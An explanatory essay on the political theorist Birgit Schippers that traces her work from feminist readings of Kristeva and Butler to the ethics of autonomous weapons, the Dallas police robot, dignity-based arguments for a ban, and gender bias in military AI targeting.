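# Birgit Schippers on autonomous weapons, gender and human rights

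## Schippers's career and the feminist theory behind her work, 2005–2018

Birgit Schippers is a political theorist and a Senior Lecturer in Law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. She writes mainly on human rights and artificial intelligence, and also on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. She came to the subject from feminist philosophy. Her first two books are studies of Julia Kristeva, the Bulgarian-French psychoanalyst and philosopher, and Judith Butler, the American philosopher best known for work on gender.

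Schippers took a diploma at the Freie Universität Berlin in 1994 and a doctorate at Queen's University Belfast in 2005, according to her profile at the University of Strathclyde. She was then Senior Lecturer in Politics at St Mary's University College Belfast for years. In her entry for Women on Air, an Irish group that helps broadcasters find women experts, she says she taught human rights, global justice and international ethics there, and that her two monographs grew out of her doctoral thesis in feminist theory. She also held a visiting fellowship at the Mitchell Institute, the centre for peace and security research at Queen's. She later turned to law, earning a Master of Laws from Queen's in 2022, and now teaches internet law and the regulation of technology. The University of London's *Dr Birgit Schippers* also lists her as a visiting research fellow at its Institute of Advanced Legal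 Studies.

Weapons are the subject of only a small part of Schippers's published work, chiefly a magazine article, *Security in the age of killer robots* (2018), and a handbook chapter from 2020. The order of her publications suggests how she came to the subject. The Kristeva book has a chapter on violence and the body. The Butler book, though a study of political philosophy, takes some of its cases from the Western interventions in Iraq and Afghanistan that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States has been killing people with armed drones since late 2001. Drones are closely related to weapons that find their own targets, and Schippers did research on both.

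### Drones and autonomous weapons

The step from armed drones to autonomous weapons is short, but it changes who picks the target. The armed drones of the 2000s were remotely piloted. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* opens by asking why it might feel wrong to use such an aircraft to watch a person in a faraway place and then kill them. In that case, a crew follows the person on a screen and someone chooses to fire. The people who launch an autonomous weapon choose a kind of target, an area and a length of time, and the weapon's sensors and software then determine which particular person or object it strikes. The same airframe could be used for either, so an observer who sees no pilot on board learns very little about which kind it is.

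In *Drones, Morality, and Vulnerability*, Coeckelbergh distinguishes targeted killing, killing at a distance and automated killing because different arguments apply to each. The worry that targeted killing makes wars easier to start applies fully to a piloted drone. Doubts about whether a machine can be a moral agent apply only once a machine takes over selecting targets.

### The book on Kristeva

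In *Julia Kristeva and Feminist Thought*, Schippers (2011) examines Kristeva's awkward relationship with feminism. Feminists have drawn heavily on Kristeva's ideas about motherhood, the body and the instability of the self, but Kristeva has kept her distance from feminism as a movement. Schippers argues that feminists disagree about Kristeva because of existing divisions within feminism, and that the dispute makes sense only when readers place her in relation to those divisions. In the chapter *Corporeal Ethics*, Schippers looks for an ethics that begins from bodies and their exposure to violence, themes that also appear in her later work.

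Nuti (2012), in *Alasia Nuti Reviews Birgit Schippers' Julia Kristeva and Feminist Thought*, admired the book but raised an objection. Kristeva had called feminism "totalitarian" for flattening the differences between people, and Nuti wrote that including her work in feminism anyway risks doing the same. Nuti weakens this objection by allowing that feminists may borrow single concepts from thinkers who never joined them, as they have from Hannah Arendt. The concept Nuti would borrow is "abjection", Kristeva's name for the process by which a person casts off whatever in the body seems dirty or shameful. Nuti suggests that, applied to a whole society, it might help to explain racism and sexism. The suggestion is Nuti's own, but it is close to the problem Schippers went on to study in Butler's work, which is how a society comes to treat some people's deaths as no loss.

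### Butler on whose life counts

*Precarious Life* (2004) is Butler's response to the political climate in the United States after the attacks of 2001. The attacks had shown Americans that strangers could hurt them, and Butler thought this might have led them to recognise how far people everywhere depend on one another. Critical Legal Thinking's *Livability* (2016) summarises Butler's argument that the violent response of the United States and its allies instead made some people's lives more precarious at the expense of others.

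*Frames of War* (2009) refines the vocabulary by distinguishing precariousness from precarity. Precariousness is the exposure to injury and death that all living beings share, because their bodies can be hurt and they need others to survive. Precarity is the greater exposure that political arrangements impose on some groups. An accountant in Glasgow and a farmer under bombardment both lead precarious lives because both are mortal, but only the farmer lives in precarity, which results from decisions that people could have made differently. Butler also writes of "vulnerability", which readers easily confuse with the other two terms. Cousens separates all three in *Corporeal Vulnerability and the Temporality of Feminist Theory*.

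Grievability is Butler's word for whether people would mourn the loss of a life, and it applies to people who are still alive. In an interview quoted in The Rumpus' *Judith Butler at Guernica* (2010), Butler said that people must see a life as grievable before they can see it as valuable. If a warring power already regards a population as socially dead, killing its members does not strike that power as a terrible act. The failure to mourn therefore comes before the killing and makes it easier. In *Precariousness and Grievability*, Butler describes those who wage war on these terms as defending the lives of certain communities against the lives of others, "even if it means taking those latter lives".

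Butler attributes this sorting of lives to the "frame", an interpretive structure that governs whom people recognise as fully alive and how they feel about them. The word comes partly from pictures. A photographer leaves some things out, and the viewer reacts to what remains. One of Butler's examples is the photographs that American guards took of the prisoners they abused at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq. Butler also takes up the anthropologist Talal Asad's question of why a suicide bombing horrifies Western audiences when killing by a state, with the law behind it, does not. Butler replies that frames have shaped the audience's feelings in advance, so that people feel revulsion at one kind of killing but not the other.

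Frames do not permanently fix how people respond, and in Butler's account criticism is possible only because of this. Butler had argued since the early work on gender that norms last only because people keep repeating them, and that a repetition can depart from the norm. A viewer of the Abu Ghraib photographs, for example, can reject the contempt in them and feel outrage on the prisoners' behalf.

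### What Schippers accepts and what she doubts

*The Political Philosophy of Judith Butler* (Schippers, 2014) treats Butler's later writings as political philosophy in their own right. At the time, most readers still associated Butler with gender theory. The political theorist Samuel Chambers wrote in an endorsement that Schippers might be the first author to take the later work seriously on its own terms. An endorsement is weak evidence of the book's quality, but this one does show what was new about it. The chapters run from the formation of the self, through the idea of the human and the paradox of violence, to a radical politics without state sovereignty. According to the publisher's summary, Schippers advocates Butler's attack on the paired opposites of modern political thought, and her cases include the interventions in Iraq and Afghanistan and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

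Her doubts are easiest to follow in two shorter pieces. The first, *Judith Butler 2009. Frames of War*, is a review of what was then Butler's latest book. She found it compelling and called Butler one of the most important social critics of the time. She singled out the discussion of torture and Butler's attack on the story that the West stands for modernity and sexual freedom and Islam for backwardness, which Butler ties to the torture of Muslim prisoners. She also set out Butler's argument that a state's claim to be invulnerable carries within it the possibility of war and torture, and gives the state a futile appearance of sovereignty. But she thought Butler had left the central concept of frames underdeveloped. Butler had put its main sources, the philosopher Jacques Derrida and the sociologist Erving Goffman, in a footnote, leaving unclear how frames relate to norms and under what historical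 conditions they arise. These gaps make the theory harder to use, because a critic who cannot explain where a frame comes from will struggle to say how to change it.

Schippers's other complaint is more fundamental and concerns Butler's distinction between precariousness, which belongs to life as such, and precarity, which politics produces. Schippers asks at what point the first turns into the second. If a child in a besieged town dies of an infection that any pharmacy could have cured, the causes include both the child's mortal body and the siege, and it is hard to see how anyone could separate their contributions. Butler needs to say which part of bodily exposure, if any, lies outside politics, because if none does, the universal condition has little content of its own. The difficulty matters because Butler bases people's obligations to each other on their sharing this condition. Schippers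 remained unconvinced that Butler's "social ontology", an account of what life is that already includes its social conditions, would satisfy the critics on this point.

### The man who fits the profile

Butler's vocabulary has an obvious use in the debate about autonomous weapons. But Schippers's writing on Butler deals with invasion, torture, detention and photography, so the following account of what the theory suggests about weapons is a reconstruction, not Schippers's own argument.

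Suppose an army releases an autonomous weapon over a valley for one night. Its software holds a target profile, a set of sensor readings that count as a target. Here the profile is an adult-sized figure, on foot after dark, carrying a long metal object within 500 metres of a house that intelligence officers have linked to an armed group. A man walks home from his field with an iron pipe on his shoulder. The readings match the profile, and the weapon kills him. Nobody in the army knew his name, and quite possibly nobody will learn it.

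Defenders of such weapons can make a serious case. A frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint may hate the people he is guarding against, or may have lost a friend that morning. The weapon operates without hatred or grief and applies the same test to everyone who crosses the valley. If prejudice is a state of mind at the moment of killing, the weapon removes it.

Butler's account places the prejudice earlier, in whatever settled whose death would count as a loss, and the weapon does not remove it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 men cross the valley and ten are fighters. A profile that catches nine of the ten fighters and wrongly matches 2% of the other men will produce about 29 matches, about 20 of them farmers. Engineers can tighten the profile and let more fighters through, or loosen it and kill more farmers. Somebody has to decide how many farmers' deaths the army will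 accept for nine fighters, because sensor readings can't settle that. A government that accepted twenty in a foreign valley would almost certainly not accept twenty in a suburb of its own capital. That gap is a difference in grievability, expressed as a software setting, so Butler's phrase "metric of grievability", which ArtReview's *A Metric of Grievability* takes for its title, fits almost literally.

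The arithmetic assumes that the sensor works equally well on everyone. If the software misreads some groups more often than others, it adds a second inequality to the first. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, gives growing concern about such "algorithmic bias" as one reason to pay special attention to weapons aimed at people rather than equipment.

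So the profile can preserve this valuation and apply it uniformly. That alone doesn't make the machine worse than the soldier, because the same society trained the soldier, who may well value the farmer's life as little as the engineers do. A written profile even has an advantage, since inspectors can test it and order a change, which nobody can do with a soldier's contempt.

The better argument against autonomous weapons comes from Butler's claim that people can break with a frame. A soldier who sees the man with the pipe up close, or a drone crew that has watched him for an hour, may notice the mud on his boots and hold fire, so every encounter gives the norm a chance to fail. An autonomous weapon applies its target profile without that chance, because it can malfunction but cannot refuse. Any objection has to come from the people who write and approve the profile, weeks earlier and far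 away, when he is to them only part of an expected error rate. How great a loss this is depends on how often soldiers and drone crews hold fire in such cases, which has to be settled by evidence about war rather than by a theory of frames.

### From describing to obliging

Grievability describes how people value lives. Even if the army mourns its own dead and would never mourn the farmer, nothing follows about what it ought to do without the further premise that the farmer's life is worth as much as a soldier's. A nationalist could accept Butler's whole description and reply that a nation is supposed to mourn its own people first.

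In *Frames of War*, Butler replies that nobody survives alone. Each person's life depends on others, many of them strangers, and so each person has a responsibility towards them. Butler presents non-violence as closer to a practice, in which people who know that violence has shaped them try to interrupt it, and not as a moral principle that stands outside social life.

This is a weak answer to the nationalist. Dependence on strangers is a reason to fear and control them as well as to care for them, and by Butler's own account the United States chose fear and control after 2001. Butler calls the pursuit of invulnerability futile, but it may work tolerably well for a powerful state for decades, while other people suffer for it. The dependence is also very uneven, since the army hardly needs the farmer whose survival depends on it.

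Schippers (2015) makes a related point in the second of her shorter pieces, *Violence, affect and ethics*, a chapter in Moya Lloyd's collection *Butler and Ethics*. She accepts that Butler explains why people should respond ethically to others. She also credits Butler with explaining the gut reactions that make one person's suffering unbearable to watch and another's easy to ignore, which political philosophy tends to neglect. But she argues that Butler cannot explain why people should *feel* ethically disposed towards others in the first place. Butler's theory has to treat feeling as a product of frames to account for indifference, and as a source of resistance to frames to account for change. People whose upbringing has left them indifferent to another person can learn that they have a duty to him and still feel nothing. Schippers concludes that Butler never settles how the obligation and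 the feeling connect.

Her criticism applies with particular force to autonomous weapons, though this application is again a reconstruction. An autonomous weapon feels nothing, so any feeling that might restrain it has to come from its designers, its commanders and the public behind them. Those people may never see the man, which is a problem for Butler's ethics if it depends on somebody witnessing suffering and responding to it.

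In later work, Butler answers the sceptic more directly. *The Force of Nonviolence* (2020) grew out of Butler's 2018 lectures at Edinburgh, and equality is central to its argument, according to the summary in the Gifford Archives. Butler argues that violence falls on some kinds of people far more than on others, and that powerful states reserve the right to define what counts as violence, so that their own attacks pass as prevention. Butler demands that all lives be equally grievable. This supplies the missing premise, so the nationalist now has to deny human equality openly. Butler has not derived equality from the facts about grief, and probably nobody could. Human rights law also starts from a commitment to equality without deriving it.

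The ArtReview piece criticizes Butler for saying almost nothing about which political forms would put into practice an ethics that values every life equally, and the same criticism applies to weapons. Equal grievability implies that an army is wrong to tolerate more wrongful deaths abroad than at home, but it does not settle whether a government should ban autonomous weapons, confine them to attacks on vehicles and radar, or require a person to approve each strike. An army that used the same profile in the foreign valley and in its own suburbs would meet this standard of equal treatment while still killing twenty farmers for every nine fighters.

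## The ethics of autonomous weapons in her writing, 2018–2020

In June 2018, Schippers wrote about autonomous weapons in *Security in the age of killer robots*, an article for the Irish public policy magazine *eolas*. She recalled that police in Dallas had killed a man with a robot two years earlier, and reported the American Civil Liberties Union's worry about what such machines would do to policing. She then argued that two disputes stand in the way of agreement on autonomous weapons, one over what "autonomy" means in a weapon and the other over when anyone may legitimately use such weapons.

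The Dallas case began on 7 July 2016 at a demonstration against the police killings of two African-American men in other cities. A gunman killed five officers and wounded seven more, along with two civilians. After negotiations with the suspect, Micah Johnson, failed, police sent in a robot carrying explosives and detonated them remotely, according to Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* When Fortune (2023) covered the subject, this was still the only known case of American police killing someone with a robot.

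### What the Dallas robot can show

A person steered the Dallas robot, and people chose the target, the place and the time, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Scientific American that in this sense it was no more a step towards "killer robots" than a remote-controlled Predator drone. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Killing with Robots* (2016) likewise classed the robot with drones because a human controlled it throughout its mission. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well software selects targets or what happens when no person selects them.

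During a standoff, the Dallas police adapted a bomb-disposal robot to deliver a bomb. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who works on policing and technology, saw in this how easily a police department could deploy more advanced weapons without oversight. In Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, she also points out that the rules on police force assume a human being is deciding about an immediate human threat. An officer in the line of fire may have only a second to decide whether to shoot, while a robot operator behind a wall has more time and is not hurt if the suspect shoots the robot. Force that was reasonable for the exposed officer may therefore be unreasonable for the operator, unless the suspect is still a danger to somebody else, as Johnson, the Dallas suspect, arguably was.

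The American Civil Liberties Union worried mainly that police departments would be more likely to use lethal robots if they had them available and trained with them, since "when you have a hammer, everything looks more like a nail." The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, thought the force used in Dallas was fairly reasonable given the danger. But it also worried about what might come next, and quoted law professor Ryan Calo's remark that the time to get nervous is when such use becomes routine.

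Police killings by robot have not become routine so far. The United States has some 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and there has been one known killing in more than six years. Public resistance may be part of the reason. In *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, Jay Stanley (2022), an analyst at the ACLU, recounts that San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a proposal in late 2022 to let police deploy robots with deadly weapons, then reversed itself in December after an outcry. Stanley wanted a flat prohibition on police using robots for violence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also opposes armed police robots under remote control. One of its reasons for opposing autonomous ones concerns investigations. After a wrongful killing, EFF expects the manufacturer to plead trade secrecy and the police and the company to blame each other.

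The link from Dallas to autonomous weapons is a forecast. The ACLU expects police robots to take over tasks gradually, first steering around obstacles, then aiming. No single upgrade would look like a decision to let a machine kill. This is plausible, but the Dallas case doesn't show that it will happen, and a city could choose to stop at any step.

If a police force did go that far, it would face a stricter standard than an army does. Under the laws of war, a soldier may generally kill an enemy fighter for being a fighter, even if the fighter is asleep. A police officer may kill only to protect life and only when nothing less will do, which requires judging the particular person and moment. Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015) argues that robots could not by themselves calm a confrontation or tell a lawful order from an unlawful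 one. In Dallas, people negotiated and then decided that negotiation had failed. An autonomous weapon in their place would have needed some test for making that decision.

### Why agreement is difficult

UNA-UK's *Killer robots* (2018), a briefing from the same summer, confirms Schippers's claim about "autonomy": it notes that states had neither a treaty on these weapons nor agreed definitions of terms such as "autonomous". A government that defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that sets its own aims in war can support a ban without giving up any weapons, because nobody is building such a machine. If the definition instead includes every weapon that fires without a person choosing the individual target, it covers land mines and the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Bode and Huelss, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and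 International Norms*, a book that Schippers endorsed, treat the growing autonomy of weapons as already under way. On that view the wider definition is more accurate, but a ban based on it would threaten weapons that states already own.

A shared definition would not help settle the dispute over legitimate use. Two people can agree that a ship's gun and a police robot are both autonomous weapons, but one of them may still accept the gun because it shoots at missiles and reject the robot because it shoots at citizens.

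In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose specifying what people must do whenever they use a weapon, instead of trying to define an autonomous weapon. Someone must be in a position to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from causing a disaster (a "fail-safe actor"), someone must be answerable for the attack (an "accountability attractor"), and a human being must make the morally significant decisions about other people's lives (a "moral agency enactor"). They reject a single level of control for all weapons, so a ship's gun firing at missiles need not meet the standard for a weapon that hunts people. This approach makes the definition of "autonomy" much less contentious. Governments still have to argue about the more important question of legitimate use, since they must decide how much control each use requires.

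### Her own position in 2018 and 2020

A month after the *eolas* article, Schippers published *Why technology puts human rights at risk* (2018) in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. She reported a "real fear" that more autonomous machines would undermine the status of human beings, and that nobody would be held to account for the harm the machines did. But she was "not sure" that rogue robots should be the focus of concern, and thought people should worry more about how humans use robots and artificial intelligence in unjust and unequal settings. She considered this worry particularly relevant to autonomous weapons.

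She also tied the weapons to surveillance, using the example of Project Maven, an American military programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. This analysis could then contribute to extrajudicial killings. Google employees protested against their company's part in the programme, with support from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The example fits her emphasis on human use because Maven's software did not fire weapons but helped people watch others, some of whom they might later kill.

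As a remedy, Schippers asked for "effective and enforceable legislative control" of artificial intelligence. This was a general demand for regulation, and her article did not include a call to ban autonomous weapons.

In 2020 she published *The Routledge Handbook to Rethinking Ethics in International Relations*, a survey with 27 chapters by many contributors. She edited the book and wrote its introduction and chapter 22, "Autonomous Weapons Systems and Ethics in International Relations". The chapter is in the part on technology, directly after Thomas Gregory's chapter on drones and the ethics of war. That part also includes chapters on border technologies, mass surveillance and the use of big data in aid. The chapters on private war and nonviolence are in a separate part on global security. This arrangement is consistent with the Conversation article, which also groups weapons with surveillance,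 but it doesn't show whether she would ban the weapons.

Schippers emphasizes that powerful states will use autonomous weapons on people whose lives they value less. If this is the trouble with them, the criticism would not apply to a state that used them even-handedly, like the army at the end of the previous section that applies the same target profile in a foreign valley and in its own suburbs. Anyone who thinks that this army still does wrong needs an objection to the weapon itself. The best-known candidate is the argument from human dignity, and one of its main proponents is Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, whom Schippers cites.

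### The argument from dignity

Heyns (2017) divides the debate into two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether a machine can follow the laws of war, above all distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. A machine that cannot follow these laws kills arbitrarily and violates the right to life. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines should have power over life and death even if they can follow the laws. Here Heyns appeals to the right to dignity as well as the right to life.

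The philosopher Peter Asaro had already called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons to preserve human morality, dignity, justice and law, as quoted in a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2018)). The lawyer Bonnie Docherty argues, as Symons reports in *Banning killer robots*, that the weapons "could not truly understand the value of an individual life". In her view, their algorithms would turn lives into numbers and so reduce the targets, soldiers as well as civilians, to objects.

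The argument can be set out in three premises:

1. An autonomous weapon cannot grasp the worth of the person it kills.
2. To kill a person without grasping that worth is to treat the person as an object.
3. Every person has a dignity that makes it wrong to treat them as an object.

It follows that autonomous weapons wrong everyone they kill, however accurate they are and whichever population they target. The army with the even-handed profile therefore does wrong in both the suburb and the valley. Schippers mentions Heyns's fear that these weapons will put machines in charge of life-and-death decisions, but in her 2018 article for The Conversation she neither states nor defends these premises. Her remark about rogue robots suggests that she would first object to the weapons on other grounds.

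Some of the strongest language about dignity comes from the debate on policing. The ICRC post quotes Heyns calling the use of "unmanned systems" to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Taken literally, "unmanned" would cover the Dallas robot, but the three premises do not, because the people who killed Johnson could grasp what his life was worth. Someone who thinks the killing violated his dignity needs a different argument, perhaps about distance, and that argument would also count against many ordinary weapons.

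*Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), a Defense One commentary on a UN meeting about the weapons, makes the common objection that dignity is too vague to settle anything. The premises need only one fairly narrow sense of the word, the prohibition on treating people as objects. Even that sense is imprecise, though. A bank that refuses a mortgage by algorithm also turns the applicant into numbers, and most people would call that annoying or unfair before they called it a violation of human dignity. Defenders of the argument need to explain why killing differs in kind from refusing a mortgage, not just why it is worse.

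### Shells and mines

If killing with something that cannot grasp a person's worth always violates dignity, then killing with artillery shells and land mines does too. Technology and Society gives the land mine as an existing example of a device "programmed to kill". The argument therefore implies that armies have violated the dignity of nearly everyone they have killed for centuries, which few of its defenders want to say.

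The natural reply is that a shell is only a tool, and understanding is up to the gunner. On this view, it matters whether a person considered the target's life before ending it, and with an autonomous weapon nobody did.

This reply covers only gunners who can see the people they are firing at, and gunners often fire at coordinates. An officer is told that there are enemy troops in a wood, orders twenty shells into it, and never learns who was there. He knows no more about the dead than an officer who releases an autonomous weapon over the same wood with a target profile for armed men. He may know less, since the weapon at least checks for something before it strikes. Mines are an even harder case for the reply, because whoever lays one knows only that somebody may step on it, perhaps years later. More than 160 states have renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, but this gives the dignity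 argument little support, because the campaign against mines relied chiefly on the harm they do to civilians.

A defender could accept these consequences and say that blind shelling and mines violate dignity too. That is consistent and perhaps right, but it makes the argument a criticism of all killing in which nobody exercises judgement about the people killed, not just killing by autonomous weapons. The amount of judgement also varies between attacks. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against one identified vehicle on an empty road for ten minutes has exercised more judgement than the officer who shelled the wood. So the argument supports a rule about how much human judgement an attack requires better than it supports a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets.

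Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, sees similar limits in the dignity argument. She accepts that autonomous weapons can be said to offend against dignity in several ways, but finds that other weapons and technologies also compromise it, and that the word has several meanings. She supports a ban, and advises opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone, because they have other strong reasons, including the extreme difficulty of complying with international law and the danger to global security. The security argument may persuade diplomats who are unmoved by appeals to dignity, because two sets of machines could start a war before anyone could stop them.

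### A weapon that makes no mistakes

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, give the opposite advice and would put dignity first. Campaigners against land mines and cluster munitions had great success with the principle of distinction, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have copied them, arguing that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. On that argument, the weapons would become acceptable if engineers solved the problem, but the objection from dignity would remain, because combatants have dignity too.

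The invented valley from the previous section shows the difference. The weapon there killed nine fighters and about twenty farmers. If better software spared all the farmers and still killed the nine fighters, the objection from distinction would no longer apply. Only someone who thinks the fighters had a claim not to be killed by a machine's decision would still have a complaint.

Rosert and Sauer are right about distinction, and it would be rash to base a permanent ban on software's current failings. But their point weakens only part of Sharkey's case. The danger to global security doesn't depend on the weapons being inaccurate, and governments might go to war more often if they had accurate ones. Once the software improves, she can drop the argument from distinction and keep the rest.

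With the improved weapon, the most serious objection to putting dignity first is also that more civilians could die. If the army would otherwise send soldiers, who would kill the same nine fighters and, being tired and frightened, three farmers as well, then forbidding the weapon for the sake of the fighters' dignity means three more farmers die. One can defend that choice. Many people think that some ways of treating a person are wrong even when they would save lives, and they refuse to torture a prisoner on those grounds. But torture is terrible to undergo, whereas a fighter selected by a machine may notice no difference from being hit by a shell. If this were really the choice, the case for the weapon would be strong. The dignity argument is most persuasive where the weapon's accuracy is uncertain and there are other objections to using it.

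### Can a machine grasp what a life is worth?

The first premise looks less safe in 2026 than it did in 2018, when Docherty could take it as obvious that an algorithm only handles numbers. A current language model can explain in detail what a farmer's death would mean to his children, and developers train such models to refuse many requests to help hurt people. A weapon that matches sensor readings against a profile does neither, but one built around a language model might, and it might even hold fire if the man with the metal object turned out to be carrying a pipe.

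Defenders can answer that describing the worth of a life is different from grasping it. The model will never die and has no children, and it produces sentences about grief by the same process as sentences about plumbing. This may well be true, but the argument now depends on a theory of understanding, which philosophers have not agreed on and diplomats will not settle. It also shares some of the weakness that Rosert and Sauer found in the argument from distinction, because it relies on machines remaining unable to do something.

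The argument would be more secure if it rested on who answers for the death, rather than on what the machine understands. When a soldier kills wrongly, the family can demand that he explain himself, and a court can punish him. Nobody can hold a weapon to account in either way that would satisfy the family, however well it talks. Amoroso and Tamburrini keep dignity among their grounds for human control, but treat it as a duty on people to exercise moral agency over the use of force themselves. In this form, the argument still holds if the software improves. It also holds in the case of the shells, provided that the officer who orders them fired into the wood has to answer for what he knew and what he failed to find out.

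Human control in this sense still covers only the people who carry out an attack. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman discusses expanding human control from military operations to democratic governance. That is closer to Schippers's concern in 2018, which was how unequal societies use their machines. An officer who studies each target in a valley, approves each strike and answers for it in court meets the demand for control over the operation, but the valley's farmers still had no say in whether the army came.

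## Gender, military AI and the campaign for a treaty, 2013–2026

In 2025 Schippers published "Just AI? Gender, power, and intersectional discrimination", a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Work*, a book on how AI is changing jobs and organisations. Intersectional discrimination is disadvantage that arises from a combination of traits, such as sex and race, and that no single trait explains. Suppose a firm's software for screening applicants accepts many Black men for warehouse jobs and many white women for office jobs, but almost no Black women for either. The firm could truthfully say that it hires both women and Black people, and the pattern would appear only if someone looked at Black women separately.

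The chapter fits the research questions on Schippers's University of Strathclyde profile. The first is how AI affects groups with protected characteristics such as sex or race. She has also led a comparative study of European laws and policies on gender, AI and digital human rights. None of the titles listed on the profile connects gender with weapons, and the arguments below come from other people.

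### How gender enters the debate on weapons

Katherine Chandler, a Georgetown University scholar and a consultant to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns in The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) that the data behind much recognition software over-represents white men, so the software recognises women of colour less reliably. A weapon might fail to register a woman of colour near a fortification as a human being, or mistake a group of women and children with partly covered faces for men of military age. In the first case, the weapon wouldn't aim at the woman, but she would be missing from any estimate of how many civilians an attack on the fortification would kill. In the second, the women and children would become targets.

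Most of the evidence comes from civilian AI, as Chandler acknowledges. It includes a review of 133 biased AI systems from 1988 to 2021, of which 44.2% showed gender bias and 25.7% showed both gender and racial bias. Because the review covered only biased systems, these figures don't show how common bias is in AI generally or in weapons.

Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it, and stresses that small groups of people write the algorithms. AI could, for instance, amplify bias through scale, because a biased target profile endangers people wherever the army installs it, while a prejudiced soldier endangers only those who pass one checkpoint.

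Ray Acheson directs the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation that also connects militarism with ideals of masculinity. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument would be roughly that armies teach soldiers to admire toughness and control, and an officer who voices concern for the people being bombed risks looking soft. A machine that kills without fear or pity would then look like the perfect soldier, and generals may want it partly for that reason.

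This is hard to test, because military ideals of masculinity also include courage, and a weapon that lets its owner kill in safety requires none. In 2013 the Pentagon dropped a new medal for drone crews after veterans objected that it outranked awards for bravery in combat. The argument also explains the demand for autonomous weapons better than it shows that they are wrong, because even if some generals want them out of vanity, the weapons might still be accurate and lawful.

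The complaint about who gets to speak is simpler. In May 2014 states held their first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Campaigners from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the year before, objected that there were no women on the expert panels. A shortage of candidates can't have been the reason, since Bonnie Docherty had already led the work on Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on the weapons. This is mainly an argument about fairness, because an all-male panel can still give good advice. But a panel drawn from a narrow group may also overlook questions such as how often a sensor mistakes a woman for a man.

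### A rule that flags every man

Chandler also fears that assumptions about men's roles will lead armies to treat civilian men as combatants. This could happen even with a perfect sensor. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 residents, 99 of the 100 fighters are men. A commander who knows this sets a weapon's target profile to flag every adult man. The sensor correctly identifies all 3,000 adult men, only 99 of whom are fighters.

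| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 99 | 1 |
| Civilians | 2,901 | 6,999 |

The rule catches 99% of the fighters, but only 99 of the 3,000 people it flags, or 3.3%, are fighters. The commander has confused the share of fighters who are men with the share of men who are fighters. Being a man does raise the probability that a resident is a fighter, from 1% to 3.3%, but nobody would think 3.3% enough to justify killing someone.

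The rule wrongly flags every civilian man in the town and no civilian women or children. A tester who reported only the average would find that it wrongly flags 29% of civilians, but would miss that all of them are men. Discussions of gender bias tend to be about harm to women, so this bias against men is easy to miss. It can also harm women. Chandler imagines a translation program, used by military intelligence, that refers to a person of unspecified gender as a man. Under this rule, that error could add a woman to the list of targets.

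### Better data or a ban

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander needs better data, and that nothing here justifies a ban. Engineers could replace the crude rule with a profile based on what people do, such as firing weapons or carrying ammunition to those who fire. If the new profile still flags 99 fighters but only 11 civilians, 90% of the people it flags are fighters. If soldiers sent into the same town would have killed 40 civilians, banning the weapon would lead to more civilian deaths. Engineers can also reduce recognition errors by training the software on more pictures of the people it misidentifies.

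But someone has to know who the fighters really were, and in war often nobody does. If the army can't enter the town after an attack, and its officers record every dead man as a fighter, the commander's original rule will be scored as correct in all 3,000 cases. Engineers who train the next version on those records will teach it the same mistake. Deleting the field for sex may not help, because the software can infer sex from height, gait or clothing. Chandler recommends a gender audit, in which testers compare a system's results by gender, age, race and ability. That would immediately expose the flaw in the commander's rule, but only if the testers had independent information about who was a civilian.

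Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks that March, argued that developers can mitigate bias but cannot eliminate it. The campaign wanted a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, partly to rule out biased automated killing. Since nobody can eliminate prejudice from soldiers either, the campaign needs to show that biased software would do more harm than biased soldiers, or that armies would find the software's mistakes harder to correct. Acheson's point about amplification would help if evidence from war supported it.

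Another reply, which does not depend on accuracy, is that sorting people into targets by machine is wrong in itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) comes close to this in a January statement that gives the loss of human dignity, alongside algorithmic bias, as a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This reply shares the difficulties of the dignity argument. A further difficulty is that the laws of war require armies to sort people, because an attacker who doesn't separate fighters from civilians has to spare everyone or kill everyone.

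So if there is a wrong here, it probably lies in how the army sorts people. A man has some control over whether he fits a target profile based on conduct, since he can put down a rifle, but he has none over whether he fits one based on sex, age or race. This is a strong reason to forbid attacks based on such traits, but that rule would be much narrower than a ban.

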